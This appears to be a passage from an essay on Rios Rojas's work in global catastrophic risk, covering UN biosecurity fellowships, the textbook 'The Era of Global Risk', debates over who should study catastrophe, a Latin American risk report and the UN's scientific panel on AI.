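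### UN fellowships on biosecurity

Rios Rojas's documented part in the UN's work with young scientists is small. In late 2025 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) marked 50 years of the Biological Weapons Convention with a programme for ten young women scientists from the Global South, who attended four weekly webinars in November and visited Geneva from 8 to 12 December. UNODA's *Young Women Active in Biosecurity Participate in Fellowship Programme* (2025) lists Rios Rojas as one of four women on a careers panel, which discussed work-life balance, workplace dynamics and how to succeed in a male-dominated field. The World Science Forum reports that she had also mentored scientists from the Global South in a UN programme on the convention while she was at Cambridge, but gives no dates or numbers.

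The office's wider programme for young scientists is much larger, but it began in 2019, before she joined the office, and there is no sign that she created or led it. UNODA's *Youth for Biosecurity Initiative* reports more than 120 participants from 99 countries. UNODA's *Youth for Biosecurity Fellows explore topics related to the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) reports over 2,400 applications for 20 places in the 2025 fellowship. Fewer than one applicant in a hundred got in, which suggests a shortage of places rather than of interested young scientists.

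### Whether mentoring gives young researchers a say

Those numbers strengthen an objection to much of this work. Mentoring can qualify more people to advise on risk, but it doesn't make anyone listen to them. If the chair of a government's expert committee fills its seats with acquaintances, training a hundred more Peruvian biologists won't change the committee's advice.

In the pandemic paper, López-Vergès and colleagues write that the Global South needs its own scientists on expert panels, and that governments should hear young researchers when they make policy. One of their reasons is that people respond better to scientists who share their language and culture, so local researchers can make public health measures easier to understand and trust. This reason applies to local scientists of any age. The paper's main reason for including younger researchers is that policies on research funding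 and careers affect them.

Most of the paper's measures of success count publications, grants or attendance. Two others, the representation of early-career researchers in science advice and changes in research budgets, come closer to measuring influence. If organisations adopted only the easier measures, a mentoring scheme could look successful while the same senior people kept making the decisions.

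The submission on do-it-yourself biology is a more practical reply. It answered a public call for evidence, so its authors didn't need an invitation to a committee, and a research assistant in Malaysia could be the first author of advice to the British government. But written evidence is far easier for officials to ignore than a member of their own committee.

Rios Rojas had more influence over who joined CSER's expert group, but the centre's preference for people already in the field favoured those with established careers. The UN fellows may attend meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, but governments make the decisions. Young scientists in the UN's programmes and their partners issued recommendations in 2021, 2022 and 2024. In December 2025 the women's group and another youth delegation wrote an update on earlier proposals and a plan for carrying them out, so presumably at least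 some of those proposals had not yet led to action.

Mentoring may still give people a say in the long run, since committees eventually need new members. Ekpa'palek's first students are now about ten years further into their careers. A survey of where they work and whether any of them advise a government would be a fairer test than the number of people Ekpa'palek has helped.

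## The Era of Global Risk and the argument over who should study catastrophe

In August 2023 Rios Rojas and three co-editors published *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), a free-to-download introductory textbook. The other editors were SJ Beard of CSER, the astronomer Martin Rees and Catherine Richards, who had worked with Rios Rojas on the *Pathways* guide. Researchers with ties to CSER wrote most of the book's ten chapters, which cover subjects from societal collapse to military AI. Rios Rojas wrote none of the chapters, so only the introduction, which she co-wrote with three other people, can count as a statement of her views.

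### What the editors say about taking part

In the introduction, the editors call for an "open and creative approach" to studying global risks that draws on the history of collapse, debates about global injustice and the diversity of people who care about humanity's future. They end by writing that this science "should be available to all" and that everyone should ask how they can contribute.

A student in Lima who reads English can download *The Era of Global Risk*, but that gives her no influence over which questions researchers ask. The invitation to contribute goes further, though the editors propose no posts, grants or translations that would help her accept it. In his preface, which he wrote alone, Rees welcomes young people mainly as campaigners, who can hope to live into the 22nd century. He also praises CSER's "idealistic young researchers".

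Rios Rojas and Beard had already tried one creative approach. In *New Narratives in Global Catastrophic Risk* (Beard, Rios Rojas and colleagues, 2022), they and two Cambridge scientists from other fields presented poems and stories about catastrophe. They had shown some of these to the expert group that October. The piece most relevant to participation is a story by Xiaolei Zhang. In it, a Chinese scientist who designs vaccines in the United States goes to renew a visa, answers questions about a university back home, and is turned away.

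### Jones on injustice as a source of risk

Rios Rojas told the UN forum in 2021 that injustice and inequality drive extreme risk, but she had little room to explain how. Natalie Jones gives a fuller account in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (2023). Jones observes that researchers have concentrated on people who might cause a catastrophe by accident or on purpose, such as a careless virologist or an apocalyptic cult. More recent work also considers institutions and economic systems. Jones argues that researchers will still misunderstand a risk if they ignore who causes it, who suffers from it and who gains from the remedies.

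Jones's main example is climate change. The United States produced about 25% of human carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, and the European Union and Britain another 22%. Africa, South America and India produced around 3% each. Yet poorer countries are more vulnerable to the damage and have less money to protect themselves. Jones argues that researchers hide this difference when they describe climate change as the sum of everyone's small choices.

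They may also miss some of the remedies. Someone who saw climate change only as a failure to coordinate would have little reason to look into investment law, debt or patents. Yet foreign investors can use investment agreements to challenge a government that introduces a carbon tax or refuses permission to extract oil. By 2018 developing countries were spending on average more than 10% of their revenue on debt repayments, which left less for flood defences or clean energy. Patents can make it harder for poorer countries to import solar technology.

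The argument works well for climate change, but that is a favourable case because the countries that did most to cause the problem are comparatively well protected from it. Injustice doesn't cause volcanic eruptions, for example, though it can affect who goes hungry after one. Jones acknowledges that climate change is only one case and calls for similar research on nuclear weapons, pandemics, volcanoes and AI.

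Jones also focuses more on the causes and effects of risk than on who studies them, so the chapter strengthens Rios Rojas's premise about injustice but doesn't show that the field needs different members.

### Wells-Jensen and Beard on who counts as an expert

Wells-Jensen and Beard (2023), in *We Have to Include Everyone*, do address membership. They write mainly about disability, and both are visually impaired. Sheri Wells-Jensen, who is blind, watched a school theatre class improvise scenes in which a fire broke out in a room with a blind person inside. In every scene the blind character had to be rescued and did nothing to solve the problem. But in a real fire the lights may fail and smoke may fill the room, so someone used to moving around without sight could be the best guide.

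From this they argue that people whom planners regard as vulnerable often know a great deal about coping with danger. They extend the point to people from the Global South, Indigenous peoples, migrants and other groups. The best experts on adapting to climate change, they suggest, may be found in the Arctic, in the tropics or on small islands rather than at elite universities. They also make the practical argument that the more people work on a problem, the better the chance that someone solves it.

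Wells-Jensen and Beard calculate how many people a catastrophe might injure, using a rule of thumb that natural disasters injure about three people for each one they kill, and wars about nine. If a catastrophe killed 10% of humanity, these ratios would leave 30% to 90% of the original population injured, which is between a third and all of the survivors. They warn that the real ratios vary widely, but even at the lower figure, a recovery plan that assumed an able-bodied workforce would fail.

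The evidence that inclusion improves research is weaker. They cite studies in which forecasters did best in teams with varied perspectives. They also suggest that disabled people may be especially likely to have the humility and adaptability of good forecasters, but they know of no research on this. Their evidence that the field already benefits from disabled researchers comes largely from Beard's experience and conversations with others. The groups on their list also know different things, so a blind academic in a rich country may understand inaccessible buildings very well but know nothing about failed monsoons.

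In their summary of the chapter, the editors call disabled and marginalised people "the real experts in vulnerability, adaptation, and resilience". Beard is one of those editors and also co-wrote the chapter, so this is not an independent endorsement, and the claim can't safely be credited to Rios Rojas.

### Cremer and Kemp on whose values define the field

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a sharper criticism. They worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER when they published *Democratising Risk* in 2021, and a book version followed in 2024. Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's most influential works share a "techno-utopian approach" made up of three beliefs:

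- Transhumanism holds that people should explore ways of using technology to become more than human.
- Total utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being in total, whoever enjoys it.
- Strong longtermism holds that, in some decisions at least, the effects on the far future should come first.

The field's definitions incorporate these beliefs. Bostrom defined existential risk to include the permanent loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development", and took that potential to mean reaching the highest feasible level of technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that, by this definition, a billion years of sustainable and equal life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe.

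The beliefs also affect priorities, because researchers often rank choices by expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Bostrom estimated that the future could hold 10^58 simulated lives. Lowering the chance of losing them by one in 10^40 would then be worth 10^18 lives, more than 100 million times the number of people alive today, so almost any present need looks trivial by comparison.

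Cremer and Kemp think few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey measured what the public in Peru or Kenya wants from the far future, and Cremer and Kemp call for research on public opinion. They also fear that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify mass surveillance or emergency powers. They propose diversifying the field and letting citizens deliberate and vote on which risks are worth taking.

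Rios Rojas's work partly overlaps with Cremer and Kemp's. In 2021 she wrote a report on foresight with Kemp and three other CSER researchers. The textbook's introduction cites Cremer and Kemp when it suggests treating extinction risk and existential risk separately, and notes that Bostrom's definition depends on assumptions about which futures are desirable. Her 2023 report on the expert group takes its formula for risk from disaster research, a field Cremer and Kemp want their colleagues to learn more from.

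Rios Rojas is milder than Cremer and Kemp about money and power. In the 2021 version of their paper, they list the billionaires and technology millionaires who funded the field, including a co-founder of CSER. The textbook's introduction has no such criticism. Its editors say little about the moral reasons for reducing extreme risks, arguing that most people would want protection from them anyway. Cremer and Kemp also want to separate the study of risks from ethics, but they insist that researchers state their values openly. Rios Rojas has mostly tried to bring more people into expert networks, while Cremer and Kemp want to give ordinary citizens a share in decisions.

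The two approaches could produce different fields. Adding a transhumanist from São Paulo would make the field more geographically diverse without changing its values. A random sample of Californians might challenge those values but wouldn't add anyone from the Global South.

### Four reasons for inclusion, and what counts against them

Cremer and Kemp cite a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individuals. Each member tries to improve an answer using their own method. The best individuals tend to use similar methods and get stuck at the same point, while members of a diverse group get stuck at different points and can build on one another's progress.

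The objection is that expertise is scarce. Few people can judge whether an engineered virus would spread, and adding ten people without training in biology would not improve the estimate. The model doesn't answer this, since it assumes that every member has some skill at the problem. It also assumes that members agree on what makes one answer better than another. Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is that people disagree about this when they discuss the long-term future, so the model helps them least on the questions they most want debated publicly. It fits practical questions better, such as which roads would close or whose warnings a community would trust.

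Fairness is one reason for wider participation. Jones's figures suggest that people who did little to cause climate change, and who will suffer badly from it, are entitled to a say in the response. The weakness of this argument is that a committee can appear to satisfy it by appointing one token member from Africa and carrying on as before. Wells-Jensen and Beard reject treating inclusion as a "box-ticking exercise" and say that organisations must seek out different opinions even when this leads to conflict. A practical test would be whether the new members can add items to the agenda, spend money or block a recommendation. Fairness may also require something other than a seat, since a country that loses its harvest might reasonably prefer debt relief to a place on an expert panel.

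Cremer and Kemp argue that a small minority should not decide which dangers everyone else must accept. But people brought in to widen participation may not represent anyone else. Peruvians did not elect Rios Rojas to represent them at Cambridge, and the academics in her expert group were not elected either. Cremer and Kemp use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as people with decision-making power whom a random draw would probably not have picked. A professor in Kingston or Nairobi who joined a powerful panel would fit that definition. Inviting scholars from more countries therefore does little for legitimacy, though it may be useful in other ways. Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot come closer to meeting the objection, but someone must still select the questions and the experts who brief the members.

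Governments are more likely to carry out a plan they helped write. But wider consultation takes time, and an outbreak can spread before 190 governments agree. According to Jones, the United States and other rich countries long treated fairness as an unnecessary obstacle to action on climate change. She says poorer countries rejected their proposals as a result, which led to 30 years of disagreement.

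Her own account of the history also contains evidence for the other side. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets only for industrialised countries, partly out of fairness. As China, Brazil and others grew, richer countries came to see the division as outdated, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped it. Fair treatment helped bring countries into the talks, but the rigid rule later became an obstacle. The sensible course is probably to consult widely while preparing for an emergency and to agree in advance on who may act quickly once it begins.

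### What a Spanish-speaking group found

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), which develops policy on global risks for Spanish-speaking countries, offers a way to check the claim about knowledge. Its *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*, apparently written around the end of 2023, examines disaster management in Brazil and the region's Spanish-speaking countries. It focuses on AI, biological risks and events that would block sunlight, such as a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption.

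It mainly adds detail about institutions, which general books on existential risk seldom provide. The team compared national disaster plans, interviewed officials in several countries, and found that the five Latin American countries with the best AI governance had all left AI out of their risk management plans. Even after COVID-19, only Ecuador, Panama and Uruguay mentioned epidemics in theirs, and only briefly. Costa Rica had gone further on cyberattacks because an attack on thirty public institutions in 2022 forced it to declare an emergency and write a plan.

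The team also wrote that if dust or soot blocked the sun, Southern Cone countries such as Argentina might still be able to feed their own people and export food. Brazil and Argentina have laboratories at the highest biosafety level, where an accident could endanger other continents. A researcher in Cambridge could have discovered all this, but would have had to know Spanish and Portuguese and spend a long time reading civil protection plans.

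ORCG's choice of hazards, however, is conventional. It takes its definitions largely from the existing field, citing Bostrom and Ord. It describes Latin American governments as biased towards nearby, familiar and immediate threats. That judgement is questionable, because disasters affected 190 million people in Latin America and the Caribbean between 2000 and 2022, and a ministry that puts floods before rogue AI may be responding to its citizens' needs. ORCG's work supports the view that regional researchers learn more about local vulnerability, but gives little sign that they would choose different global priorities.

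The group has some ties to Rios Rojas's circle. One of its seven authors was also affiliated with CSER, and the team interviewed Rios Rojas and thanks her for comments. According to ORCG's summary, which doesn't quote her directly, the interview covered the language and cultural barriers that keep people from the Global South out of global projects, and how rarely existential risks from AI and biology are discussed in the region. Suggested funders included the World Bank and foreign embassies, so a Latin American programme would depend on outside donors.

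### The UN's scientific panel on AI

ORCG urges Latin American governments to join international work on AI so that they can influence the rules instead of having others impose them. The UN has since put wider participation into practice through the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

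The resolution calls for regional and gender balance, with one co-chair from a developed country and the other from a developing one. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Americans and Britons can therefore hold at most four of the 40 seats, or 10%, far less than their countries' share of the research on catastrophic risk. The limit applies to nationality, not to the country where a member works, so a Peruvian employed in California would formally add to the panel's diversity, much as Rios Rojas did in the expert group.

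The panel's main task is to publish a yearly summary of research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and present it to a UN meeting on AI governance. The summary must be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. The panel cannot inspect a company, demand its test results or stop it from releasing a model.

Broad membership should improve the panel's knowledge, since researchers from more countries can report how AI affects people there. These researchers also help write the assessment, so they are more than token members. Broad membership does less for legitimacy, because members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent a government or a public. Inclusion may make adoption more likely in countries that gain a voice, but the United States, home to most of the companies with the strongest AI models, voted against the panel. It still holds most of the power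 to reduce the risks that experts from the Global South now have a larger part in describing.
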